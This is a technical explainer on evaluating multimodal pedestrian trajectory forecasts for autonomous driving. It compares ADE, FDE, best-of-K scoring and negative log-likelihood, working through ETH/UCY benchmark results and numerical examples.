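# Scoring multimodal pedestrian trajectory forecasts for autonomous driving: what ADE, FDE and negative log-likelihood measure and where they mislead

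## How a pedestrian forecast is made and scored

Pedestrian trajectory forecasting estimates where people on foot will be over the next few seconds, given where they have just been. Mobile robots use these forecasts to move through crowds, and self-driving vehicles use them to decide when to slow down or steer. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it has to start braking before a pedestrian is in its way, based on an estimate of where that person is going. Road accidents kill more than 1.3 million people a year, and almost half of them are vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020).

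Driver-assistance systems already do some limited forecasting. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians predicts one or two seconds ahead, typically with a simple motion model, and brakes if the driver cannot avoid a collision. Herman and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch argue that a self-driving vehicle needs to predict further ahead, because it must handle ordinary encounters as well as near-collisions, and because passengers and pedestrians expect it to react early and smoothly.

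### From detection to planning

In many self-driving vehicles, forecasting is the third of four steps. Detection software finds pedestrians in camera images and in the point clouds of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tracking software links the detections over time, giving each pedestrian a history of positions on the ground. The forecasting model extends each history into the future. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, then uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). According to the same survey, Waymo keeps the steps as separate modules and tests each one independently, while Tesla forecasts directly from video with a single network.

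Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the later ones. Pedestrians are hard to detect by lidar. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give a top score of 56% for pedestrians on the KITTI driving benchmark, against 93% for vehicles. They also note that researchers train forecasting models on clean histories, whereas the histories in a moving vehicle are often noisy or have gaps. The usual forecasting benchmarks leave this problem out because they supply accurate past positions and measure only how well the model continues them.

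### Why one path is not enough

A pedestrian at the kerb might be equally likely to stay there or to cross, and so in a few seconds will be either still at the kerb or 4 metres into the road. A model that can output only one position, and is trained to minimise the squared distance to the actual outcome, will learn to forecast the midpoint, where the pedestrian will not be in either case. Forecasting the kerb is exactly right half the time and wrong by 4 metres the other half, for an average squared error of 8 square metres. Forecasting the midpoint is wrong by 2 metres every time, for an average squared error of 4 square metres. Training on plain distance instead removes the push towards the midpoint, but it still doesn't favour the two possible outcomes, because the kerb, the far position and every point between them have the same average error of 2 metres.

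Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, argued that the models of their time learned an "average behavior" because training minimised the distance to a single recorded path. *DONUT* (2025), which introduces a forecasting model for road traffic, gives the example of an intersection, where the best single forecast under the displacement errors would be to stop in the middle. A milder version of the problem appears with real pedestrians in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026), which presents a model with one output path per person. In the plotted examples where someone turns, the model gets the initial direction right but then predicts a gentler curve than the person walked. The paper plots one example per scene, so this is only an illustration. Still, the model had lower average errors than all eight methods it was compared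 with, so a model can have low errors and get the shape of a turn wrong.

For this reason most current models give several answers. Some output a probability distribution directly. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) produces five numbers for each future time step, which set the centre, spread and tilt of a two-dimensional bell curve over the ground. Others output complete sample paths. *Social GAN* takes a random input along with the pedestrian's history and produces another path for each new random input. Both kinds of model treat the future path as a random variable and aim to approximate its true distribution, given what all the pedestrians in the scene have done so far. *AGMA* (2026) states this target explicitly.

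### The standard task and the ETH/UCY recordings

Most researchers use the same version of the task. The model receives 8 past positions of each pedestrian, one every 0.4 seconds, covering 3.2 seconds of walking. It forecasts the next 12 positions, which cover 4.8 seconds, or about six metres at an ordinary walking pace. A sampling model produces K such paths for each pedestrian, and by convention K is 20. Alahi and colleagues used the 8 and 12 steps in 2016. *Social Graph Mamba* (2026), *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) and *DD-MDN* (2026) still use them.

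A fixed protocol matters because errors grow with the time a forecast covers. In *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Drone Datasets*, Westny, Olofsson and Frisk (2024) compared studies that used drone recordings of traffic and found that forecasts ran for 2.4 to 6 seconds, with 0.08 to 1 second between positions. An error of half a metre therefore doesn't indicate the same accuracy across these studies.

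The standard task uses the ETH/UCY recordings, which *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) calls the de facto main benchmark. The ETH part comes from *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009), a paper on tracking people in video. The UCY part comes from *Crowds by example* (Lerner and colleagues, 2007), which aimed to simulate crowds by copying what real people did in similar situations. A fixed camera filmed each of the five scenes from above. ETH shows the pavement below the main building of the Swiss university ETH, HOTEL the area in front of a hotel and a light-rail stop, ZARA1 and ZARA2 a stretch outside shops, and UNIV a university campus. Finet and colleagues count 2,206 pedestrians in 54.5 minutes of recordings, while Gupta and colleagues counted 1,536. Researchers train a model on four scenes,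 test it on the fifth, repeat this until each scene has served as the test, and average the five results. This is meant to test the model in a place that was not in its training data, but ZARA1 and ZARA2 show the same place, so a model tested on one has trained on the other. A few papers split the data differently. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), for example, trains mainly on 70% of each dataset and tests on the rest, so that training and test data resemble each other.

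### Errors in metres

Write $y_t$ for the pedestrian's actual position at forecast step $t$, and $\hat{y}^{(k)}_t$ for the position in sample $k$. With $T = 12$ steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) of that sample are

$$\text{ADE}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE}^{(k)} = \lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_T - y_T\rVert .$$

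The double bars mean straight-line distance. ADE is therefore the average distance between the pedestrian's forecast and actual positions across all forecast time steps, and FDE is the distance at the last one. Both are in metres, and researchers average them over all pedestrians in the test scene.

Alahi and colleagues credit ADE to Pellegrini and colleagues and report FDE alongside it, as do most later papers. FDE was already in use before Alahi and colleagues' paper. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a broad survey of the field, lists Chung and Huang in 2010 as the earliest users of FDE in its table of metrics.

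Early papers defined ADE differently. Alahi and colleagues described it as a mean square error, whereas Gupta and colleagues defined it as an average distance, which is now the usual meaning. Their results for Social LSTM, the model Alahi and colleagues introduced, also differ. Averaged over the five scenes, Alahi and colleagues report an ADE of 0.27 and an FDE of 0.61, while Gupta and colleagues list 0.72 and 1.54 metres over the same 12 steps. Squaring cannot fully explain the gap, because both papers define FDE as a plain distance and it differs by a similar factor. ADE values may therefore not be comparable when a paper copies them from earlier work instead of running the models itself.

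Two samples can have the same ADE but different FDEs. Suppose a forecast covers three steps, and sample A misses the pedestrian by 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 metres while sample B misses by 0.5 metres at every step. The ADE of A is (0.1 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.5 metres, the same as B's, but A has an FDE of 1.0 metres and B has an FDE of 0.5 metres. Sample A starts close to the true path and drifts away, perhaps because the pedestrian turned, whereas B stays at a constant distance from it. ADE does not distinguish these cases, and FDE does so using only the error at the last step.

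### Choosing one sample out of many

With 20 samples there are 20 values of each error, and many researchers combine them by taking the mean. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* objects that the mean favours models that output a single point and penalises spread. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb now has a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of crossing. One model matches these chances, placing 60% of its samples at the kerb and 40% at the far position. Its mean error is 1.6 metres if the pedestrian stays, because 40% of the samples are 4 metres off, and 2.4 metres if the pedestrian crosses, because 60% are. The expected mean error is therefore 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.92 metres. Another model puts every sample at the kerb. Its expected mean error is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 metres, so it gets the better score despite leaving out the crossing entirely.

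The common alternative is to keep only the best value:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\,\text{ADE}^{(k)}, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\,\text{FDE}^{(k)} .$$

Scoring the closest of several samples goes by many names, including best-of-N, minimum over N, oracle and variety loss. The earliest work that *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* cites for it is by Walker and colleagues in 2016. Gupta and colleagues applied it to ETH/UCY, drawing up to 20 samples for each pedestrian. *Social Graph Mamba* calls the step "oracle selection", and the term fits because nobody can pick the closest sample until the pedestrian's actual path is known. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) objects that a machine has to act on the forecasts before anyone can know which sample will be right.

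The two minima may also come from different samples. If A stays the same but B moves slightly farther out, so that it misses by 0.6 metres throughout, A has the lower ADE (0.5 against 0.6) and B has the lower FDE (0.6 against 1.0). The formulas above would then give 0.5 and 0.6, although neither path achieves both. Some researchers avoid this by choosing one sample and reporting both of its errors, but they disagree on how to choose it. The toolbox of Westny and colleagues takes the sample with the lowest FDE, and the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) defines the most accurate path in the same way. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) takes the sample with the lowest average error and reports its FDE.

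| How the sample is chosen | Reported minADE | Reported minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each error | 0.5 m (A) | 0.6 m (B) |
| Lowest FDE, as in Westny and colleagues | 0.6 m (B) | 0.6 m (B) |
| Lowest ADE, as in *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* | 0.5 m (A) | 1.0 m (A) |

The forecasts are identical in all three rows, but the reported minFDE ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 metres. The formula in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* allows a fourth reading. Taken literally, it uses the closest sample at each time step separately, which would join the beginning of A to the end of B and give an average of 0.37 metres. The invented numbers exaggerate the effect, and with 20 samples the best sample by one measure will often be the best or nearly the best by the other. But the scores in different papers seldom differ by much either, and two papers can use "minFDE" for different quantities.

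### The probability of what happened

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does without any choice of sample. If $q$ is the probability density that the model assigns to future paths, given the observed positions $x_1, \dots, x_8$, then

$$\text{NLL} = -\log q(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_8),$$

which is low when the forecast gave a high density to the path that the pedestrian took, and which researchers can compute for a model that only produces samples once they have estimated a density from those samples.

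### Only one future per pedestrian

ADE, FDE and negative log-likelihood (NLL) all compare a forecast with a single recorded path. The forecast is meant to match the distribution of possible futures, but the recording shows only the one that happened. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 30% chance of crossing, and one model forecasts 30% while another forecasts 5%. If the pedestrian stays, the second model gets the better NLL because it gave staying a higher probability, even though its forecast was worse. Across 1,000 pedestrians in the same position, about 300 would cross, and the first model would have the better average NLL.

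Every situation in a recording of a real street occurs only once, because each pedestrian has a particular history, particular neighbours and a private destination. Researchers therefore average over many different pedestrians. They can use this average to assess a model as a whole, but not to check whether the 30% was right for the person at the kerb. No metric can compare a forecast directly with the true distribution for one real pedestrian, because nobody knows that distribution.

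*Future-Oriented Navigation* (2025) notes that real datasets come without true distributions and with too little data to estimate them, so its evaluation uses a simulated crossroads where a pedestrian may go straight on, turn left or turn right. The researchers know the true distribution because they built the scene, and they can compare the forecast with it using measures such as the earth mover's distance. This distance is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. The comparison tests the forecast directly, but only for pedestrians whose behaviour the researchers specified.

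With real pedestrians, then, researchers have to decide what a single path can fairly be used to judge, and they have come to four main views:

- The closest of 20 samples is the only one to score, because the other 19 may describe things that the pedestrian could equally well have done.
- The score should be the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, since a model ought to gain or lose by how likely it made each future.
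- Every sample should count, and the samples should cover all pedestrians in a scene together, so that stray paths and forecasts in which two people walk through each other worsen the score.
- A forecast is only as good as its effect on the vehicle, and Herman and colleagues accordingly want a metric that starts from what the driving system needs to know about a pedestrian.

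## The case for scoring only the closest of 20 samples

Suppose a model draws 20 paths for the pedestrian at the kerb, 12 that stay and 8 that cross, and the pedestrian stays. The 8 crossing paths may still have been good forecasts, because the pedestrian could easily have crossed. People who favour best-of-K scoring conclude that a metric should not count them as errors. *PRECOG* (2019), which introduces a forecasting model for road traffic, makes this argument most directly, saying that averaging the error over all samples penalises a model for showing decisions that people "could have made, but did not". *PLOP* (2020), which presents another traffic model, gives the same reason for scoring only the best path, however little confidence the model had in it.

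The resulting score measures coverage, meaning whether at least one sample came close to what the pedestrian did. *FlowATC* (2026), which forecasts aircraft paths, describes it this way and adds that a model with good coverage needs fewer samples to get one close. The score does not measure how much probability the model gave that path. *PRECOG* reports both quantities. In simulated traffic with two vehicles, two of its models gave almost the same probability to what happened (scores of 0.577 and 0.579, where lower is better), but the best of 12 samples had a mean squared error of 0.45 for one model and 0.63 for the other.

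Best-of-K is also easier to apply because it needs only a set of paths, whereas computing the likelihood of a whole path requires a probability density over whole paths. According to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), many current models output either a separate distribution for each time step or a fixed set of K paths, and neither defines such a density. *PRECOG*'s results include no likelihood for two of the models, DESIRE and Social GAN, so only the best-sample error compares all of them. That comparison is fair only if every model draws the same number of samples, because the error falls as K grows.

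The score is also in metres. Herman and colleagues say that probabilistic metrics tend to be hard to interpret, as the values in *Trajectron++* (2020), which presents a widely used forecasting model, show. On the ETH scene it lists an NLL of 15.70 for Social GAN and 1.31 for its own best version. The lower value is better, but neither shows how far the predicted paths were from the pedestrian. A minFDE of 0.31 metres at the end of a six-metre walk is much easier to understand. *TrajFlow* (2023) chose best-of-20 mainly for this reason. It also argues that NLL is of limited use when each case has only one recorded future, but this is less convincing, because averaging over many pedestrians helps with that problem and minADE depends on the same single recording.

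### How the convention arose

Finet and colleagues credit minADE and minFDE to *DESIRE* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2017). That paper forecast the paths of road users in the KITTI driving recordings and in drone videos of a university campus, not in ETH/UCY. The model drew 50 samples for each road user, ranked them, and adjusted them to fit the scene. Lee and colleagues then reported the smallest error among the top-ranked samples, which they called the oracle error.

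In the DESIRE paper's KITTI results, a network trained to output a single path missed by 3.86 metres on average four seconds ahead. One random sample from a basic sampling network missed by 6.16 metres, but the closest of five missed by only 3.07. For the full DESIRE model, the top-ranked path missed by 4.45 metres and the closest of the top five by 2.06. The single-path network is therefore the most accurate of the three when each model gets one attempt, but both sampling models beat it when they get five.

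Lee and colleagues argued that a single-path network with a low error is not necessarily better, because it may just be averaging several futures. They also took the rapid improvement with more samples as confirmation that the future is multimodal. That doesn't quite follow, because the closest of five attempts scattered around one central path would also tend to be more accurate than a single random attempt, even if pedestrians and drivers had only one kind of future.

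A year later, Gupta and colleagues applied best-of-K to ETH/UCY with Social GAN, using 20 samples in their main results. They also used the same idea in training.

### Training only the closest sample

Gupta and colleagues had found that their model produced very similar paths whatever random input it received. Drawing 20 samples from such a model gives 20 versions of nearly the same forecast. To spread them out, they added what they called a variety loss:

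$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{variety}} = \min_{k}\,\lVert Y - \hat{Y}^{(k)}\rVert ,$$

where $Y$ is the recorded path and $\hat{Y}^{(k)}$ is sample $k$. For each training example the model draws K samples, and only the closest one contributes to this loss. A second network, which learns to tell real paths from generated ones, provides another loss that is meant to keep the samples plausible.

In the kerb example, the variety loss separates the samples because it adjusts only the closest one. Suppose a model draws two samples, ending 1 metre and 3 metres into the road. If the recorded pedestrian crosses to the 4-metre mark, the loss moves only the 3-metre sample outwards. If the next pedestrian stays, it moves only the 1-metre sample back towards the kerb. Over many pedestrians, one sample moves towards staying and the other towards crossing. Training both samples on squared distance to every recorded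 path would pull both towards an average position. The variety loss covers both outcomes, but the share of samples it gives to each may not match how often people choose it.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect by varying the number of samples in training and in scoring. The table gives their results for 12 forecast steps, averaged over the five ETH/UCY scenes. The LSTM is a plain recurrent network that outputs one path.

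| Model | Samples in training | Samples in scoring | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 0.70 m | 1.52 m |
| Social GAN | 1 | 1 | 0.74 m | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN | 1 | 20 | 0.67 m | 1.41 m |
| Social GAN | 20 | 20 | 0.58 m | 1.18 m |

They concluded that drawing more samples without the variety loss does not improve accuracy, but their own figures show a small improvement of 9% in ADE and 8% in FDE. Adding the variety loss brings the total improvement to 22% and 23%, and they report an average of 33% with 100 samples. Extra samples therefore help a little by themselves and considerably more when the model has learned to spread them.

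The effect was similarly small in a recent experiment with a different model. In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026) trained STGAT on squared error, without a variety loss. On ETH/UCY, its central path had an average ADE of 0.58 metres and an average FDE of 1.18 metres. The best of 20 samples had 0.53 and 1.08 metres, both about 8% lower.

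The benefit of the variety loss also differed between scenes. When scoring used 20 samples, the loss reduced Social GAN's ADE from 1.03 to 0.81 metres on ETH and from 0.90 to 0.72 metres on HOTEL. On UNIV, ADE rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.60 metres.

With one sample each, Social GAN was slightly worse than the LSTM, which Gupta and colleagues explain by noting that a single sample may be a plausible future other than the one that happened. Social GAN led only when it had 20 samples and the LSTM had one. This is consistent with the best-of-K view, since a model that can describe only one future ought to lose to one that covers several. But we can't tell from the score how much of the lead comes from better forecasts and how much from the extra samples.

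Best-of-20 scores also did not reflect an improvement that Gupta and colleagues cared about. They built a version of Social GAN that combines information about everyone in the scene. In constructed encounters, its simulated pedestrians avoided each other where those of the simpler version collided, but its errors on ETH/UCY were slightly higher, at 0.61 and 1.21 metres.

### Why researchers still use it

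Finet and colleagues say minADE and minFDE are still the dominant metrics and call them useful but insufficient. Papers from 2026 continue to report them on ETH/UCY, often because earlier papers did. *SAIL* (2026), which focuses on rare and difficult cases, uses them on ETH/UCY "for consistency with existing methods".

This consistency lets researchers compare models across years. Social GAN's average best-of-20 errors in 2018 were 0.58 and 1.18 metres. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) lists 0.29 and 0.49 for a 2022 model and 0.20 and 0.34 for a 2024 model, and *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) reports 0.21 and 0.31 for its own. These figures give only a rough record of eight years of progress, because some papers copy their comparison figures, as *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* does for two earlier models. Still, researchers who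 switched to another metric would have to rerun the older models before they could compare anything.

Some researchers keep the metric while acknowledging its faults. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE*, from May 2026, follows the usual protocol "for fair comparison" but concedes that best-of-K "favors multimodal predictors". It leaves likelihood and calibration to future work. The model outputs a Gaussian for each position and its training already uses the NLL of that Gaussian, so the lack of a density cannot fully explain why the paper leaves likelihood out.

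*MGF* (2024) goes further and objects that the score encourages only finding one path that matches the recording. It still uses best-of-K as its main metric, with the average distance between pairs of samples as a secondary measure of diversity. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) cites five works that question the approach, but uses it so that readers can compare its results with those on standard datasets. Comparability is a good reason to keep reporting minADE and minFDE, but it doesn't show that they measure the right thing or justify reporting them alone.

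### The vehicle does not know which sample is closest

In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the mean error of 20 samples for each vehicle because nobody can pick the closest sample in advance. They argued that the minimum error may overestimate a model's performance by allowing occasional "lucky" samples.

One reply is that the score tests the whole set and is not meant to imply that the vehicle could choose from it. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026), which tests a driving model for heavy trucks, makes this point about its own best-of-16 results. The reply is stronger for pedestrians than for trucks. A truck has to follow one of its candidate paths, but a planner can consider several pedestrian paths at once and slow down if any of the likely ones enters the road. However, a planner that uses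 the whole set also reacts to the other 19 samples, and best-of-20 would give the same score even if all 19 were absurd.

Other researchers score the path to which the model assigns the highest probability, which a vehicle could identify in advance. *Trajectron++* outputs such a path as well as samples. *Snapshot* (2024), a study of pedestrians in city traffic, scores only the most likely path "to allow for a fair comparison", which is almost the same reason other papers give for using best-of-20.

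A change to a model can improve one score and worsen the other. *Legs Over Arms* (2026) tested whether giving a robot's forecasting model the positions of pedestrians' joints improved its forecasts. With upper-body joints, minFDE, the endpoint error of the closest sample, improved from 0.64 to 0.58 metres, but the ADE of the most likely path worsened from 0.71 to 0.83 metres. With lower-body joints, both scores improved.

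A third option is to average the samples into one path and score that. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* warns that when several routes are possible, the average may be a path nobody could take, such as one through an obstacle.

The pedestrian in the earlier example has a 60% chance of staying at the kerb and a 40% chance of ending up 4 metres into the road. The table uses this example to show what the mean error, the most likely path and best-of-20 each reward. It gives the expected error for three models that differ only in how many of their 20 samples cross.

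| Samples that cross | Mean error | Error of the most likely path | Best-of-20 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 (the true 40%) | 1.92 m | 1.60 m | 0 m |
| 1 of 20 | 1.64 m | 1.60 m | 0 m |
| None | 1.60 m | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |

As before, the mean error favours the model that leaves out the crossing. This is a general property of the mean. Let $c(s)$ be the expected distance between a sample $s$ and what the pedestrian does. The expected mean error of K samples is then

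$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c\big(\hat{y}^{(k)}\big).$$

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so a model gets the best score by using the forecast with the lowest $c$ for all 20 samples. At the kerb, $c$ is 1.6 metres for staying and 2.4 metres for crossing, so every crossing sample makes the score worse.

The best single forecast is often a central one. Suppose a pedestrian in an open square is equally likely to go straight on, end up 2 metres to the left or end up 2 metres to the right. A model that always forecasts straight on has a mean error of (0 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 metres. A model that forecasts each outcome a third of the time describes the pedestrian correctly but has a mean error of 1.78 metres. *Diverse and Admissible Trajectory Forecasting through Multimodal Context Understanding* (2020) treats a large mean error as a sign of spread, and measures the diversity of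 a model's forecasts by dividing the mean FDE by the minFDE.

Scoring only the most likely path avoids this penalty, but it ignores the rest of the forecast and so cannot distinguish the three models at the kerb. Best-of-20 scoring penalises a model that omits the crossing, the omission most likely to matter to a driver, but it cannot distinguish a model that gives crossing its true 40% chance from one that gives it 5%.

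## The case for scoring the probability given to what happened

Those two models give different probabilities to crossing, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores that probability. With two possible outcomes, NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A 40% forecast of crossing scores −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if the pedestrian crosses and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the pedestrian stays. The true chance of crossing is 40%, so this forecast's expected score is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.67. The table compares this forecast with others for the same pedestrian. Lower is better in every column.

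| Forecast chance of crossing | NLL if the pedestrian crosses | NLL if the pedestrian stays | Expected NLL | Expected best-of-20 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0 | infinite | 1.60 m |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0 m |
| 40% (true) | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 m |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.05 | 0 m |

A model loses by understating the chance of crossing and also by overstating it.

### Why the true probabilities score best

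The same holds for any distribution of future paths. Write $p$ for the true density and $q$ for the forecast. Since $-\log q = -\log p + \log(p/q)$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = \underbrace{-\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the pedestrian is, and no model can change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the increase in expected negative log-likelihood from forecasting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge \int p\,(1 - q/p)\,dy \ge 1 - \int q\,dy = 0$, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution. At the kerb, the entropy is 0.67, and the forecasts of 5% and 80% have divergences of 0.56 and 0.38.

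Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. (They treat scores as rewards, so their signs are reversed here.) NLL is strictly proper. The mean error of 20 samples is not proper, because it gives a better score to the model that leaves out the crossing.

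The entropy term also limits which scores researchers can compare. A model can have a higher NLL in one scene than in another just because people in the first scene are harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations. An NLL of zero has no special meaning either. A density can exceed 1 per square metre, which makes the NLL negative, and switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 10,000 = 9.21 to the score of each position without changing the forecast.

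### What a planner does with the probabilities

Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to the delay from slowing down for the pedestrian at the kerb, and a penalty of 10 to failing to slow for someone who crosses. The expected penalty for driving on is then 10 times the probability of crossing, so the vehicle should slow down whenever that probability is above 10%. With the true probability of 40%, the expected penalty for driving on is 4, and the planner slows down. With a forecast of 5%, the planner calculates a penalty of 0.5 and drives on. Both forecasts include a crossing path, so including that path is not enough to ensure the right decision.

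*DD-MDN* makes this argument for pedestrian forecasting in general, saying that path planning relies on probability estimates but that the vast majority of forecasting methods attach none to their paths. *PRANK* (Biktairov, Stebelev and colleagues, 2020), which presents a forecasting method from Yandex's self-driving group, objects that best-of-K ignores the weights a model gives its paths. A model can therefore improve its score by producing a varied set of paths even when it gives only one a high probability.

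Biktairov and colleagues placed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre around each weighted path and computed the likelihood of the path the vehicle took. On their company's own recordings of vehicles, going from one mode to five barely changed the ADE, from 1.302 to 1.309 metres, but improved the NLL from 2.12 to 1.56. They calculated ADE from a single path, so the experiment shows what a single-path error misses but does not test best-of-K.

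### Calculating the score

For a model that outputs one Gaussian for each future position, with centre $\mu_t$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, the score at step $t$ is

$$\text{NLL}_t = \ln 2\pi + \tfrac12 \ln\det\Sigma_t + \tfrac12\,(y_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(y_t-\mu_t).$$

The last term is the squared error relative to the spread the model predicted. Predicting a wider spread reduces this term but increases the middle one.

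A Gaussian mixture has several components, each with its own centre, covariance and weight $\alpha_m$. Its score is

$$\text{NLL}_t = -\ln \sum_{m} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(y_t \mid \mu_m, \Sigma_m).$$

Suppose a model places one component at the kerb and another 4 metres into the road, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the pedestrian crosses to the 4-metre mark, the kerb component adds almost nothing to the probability density there. The NLL is 1.37 if the crossing component has a weight of 40%, and 3.45 if it has a weight of 5%.

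Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, describe the usual way to build a density for a model that only produces samples, which is a kernel density estimate (KDE). At each future step, the researcher places a small bump $K_h$ on the position in each of $S$ samples and averages the bumps:

$$\hat q_t(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} K_h\big(y - \hat y^{(s)}_t\big).$$

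The score is minus the logarithm of this density at the pedestrian's actual position, averaged over the steps. *Trajectron++* used 2,000 samples. The score depends on the number of samples, the width of the bumps and any lower limit the researcher sets on the density.

The average of the NLLs at each step is a proper score, but it is not the NLL of the whole path, and it does not measure how the positions join up. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to pass a tree on the left or on the right. One model's samples each stay on one side, while another model's samples switch sides at random from step to step. Both models have the same distribution of positions at every step, so they get the same average score, although the second one describes people zigzagging through the tree.

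*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) avoids this by treating a pedestrian's whole future path as a single point with two coordinates per step, so each component of its mixture is a complete path with its own uncertainty. *DD-MDN* trains on both versions, using the step-by-step mixture to estimate where a pedestrian may be at a given moment and the whole-path mixture to produce realistic paths.

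### A narrow forecast and a wide one

The simplest case for seeing what NLL rewards is a round Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If the pedestrian ends up a distance $r$ from its centre, the score is

$$\text{NLL} = \ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In this example, a narrow forecast (σ = 0.2 metres) and a wide one (σ = 0.5 metres) have the same centre, so they have the same displacement error. Most pedestrians end up 0.1 metres from the centre, and the rest end up 1 metre away.

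| | Narrow (σ = 0.2 m) | Wide (σ = 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL for an error of 0.1 m | −1.26 | 0.47 |
| NLL for an error of 1 m | 11.12 | 2.45 |
| Average if 5% miss by 1 m | −0.64 | 0.57 |
| Average if 20% miss by 1 m | 1.22 | 0.87 |

The narrow forecast gains 1.73 on every accurate case and loses 8.67 on every miss, so it has the better average as long as it misses fewer than about 17% of pedestrians by a metre. NLL penalises a confident miss heavily, but enough accurate forecasts elsewhere can offset it.

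The forecast with the better NLL can still be dangerously wrong about rare cases. When the forecast misses 5% of pedestrians by a metre, the narrow forecast puts the chance of an error above 0.9 metres at about 1 in 25,000, and the wide one puts it at about 1 in 5. The true figure is 1 in 20, so a planner would be much safer with the wide forecast. A mixture that gives 95% weight to the narrow Gaussian and 5% to one with σ = 0.7 metres scores better than both, with an average NLL of −0.89. Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution scores best on average, but not that the better-scoring of two wrong forecasts is more useful.

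NLL also does not measure the consequences of a miss. The narrow forecast scores 11.12 for a 1-metre error whether the pedestrian is a metre further along the pavement or a metre further into the road, even though only the second pedestrian might be hit.

### How the score entered pedestrian forecasting

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported likelihoods for forecasts of people's movements in 2018. Kothari and colleagues credit the KDE version to Ivanovic and Pavone's *The Trajectron* (2019), which introduced the predecessor of Trajectron++. *Trajectron++* also cites a 2019 paper by Thiede and Brahma.

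The KDE lets researchers compare models with different kinds of output, but only if they can run each model. *Trajectron++* could not score two competitors, SoPhie and MATF, because neither was publicly available. *Trajectory Prediction with Latent Belief Energy-Based Model* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on ADE and FDE and reports NLL for its model, LB-EBM, in an appendix, because few papers had reported NLL on the same recordings.

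The table combines results from these two papers. It is of historical interest only, because the Trajectron++ figures predate a correction for a data leak. One version of Trajectron++ learned to forecast velocities and added them up to get positions, while the other trained directly on the distribution of positions.

| Scene | Social GAN | Trajectron | Trajectron++ (velocities) | Trajectron++ (positions) | LB-EBM |
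|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 15.70 | 2.99 | 1.80 | 1.31 | 2.34 |
| HOTEL | 8.10 | 2.26 | −1.29 | −1.94 | −1.16 |
| UNIV | 2.88 | 1.05 | −0.89 | −1.13 | 0.54 |
| ZARA1 | 1.36 | 1.86 | −1.13 | −1.41 | −0.17 |
| ZARA2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | −2.19 | −2.53 | −1.58 |
| Average | 5.80 | 1.79 | −0.74 | −1.14 | −0.01 |

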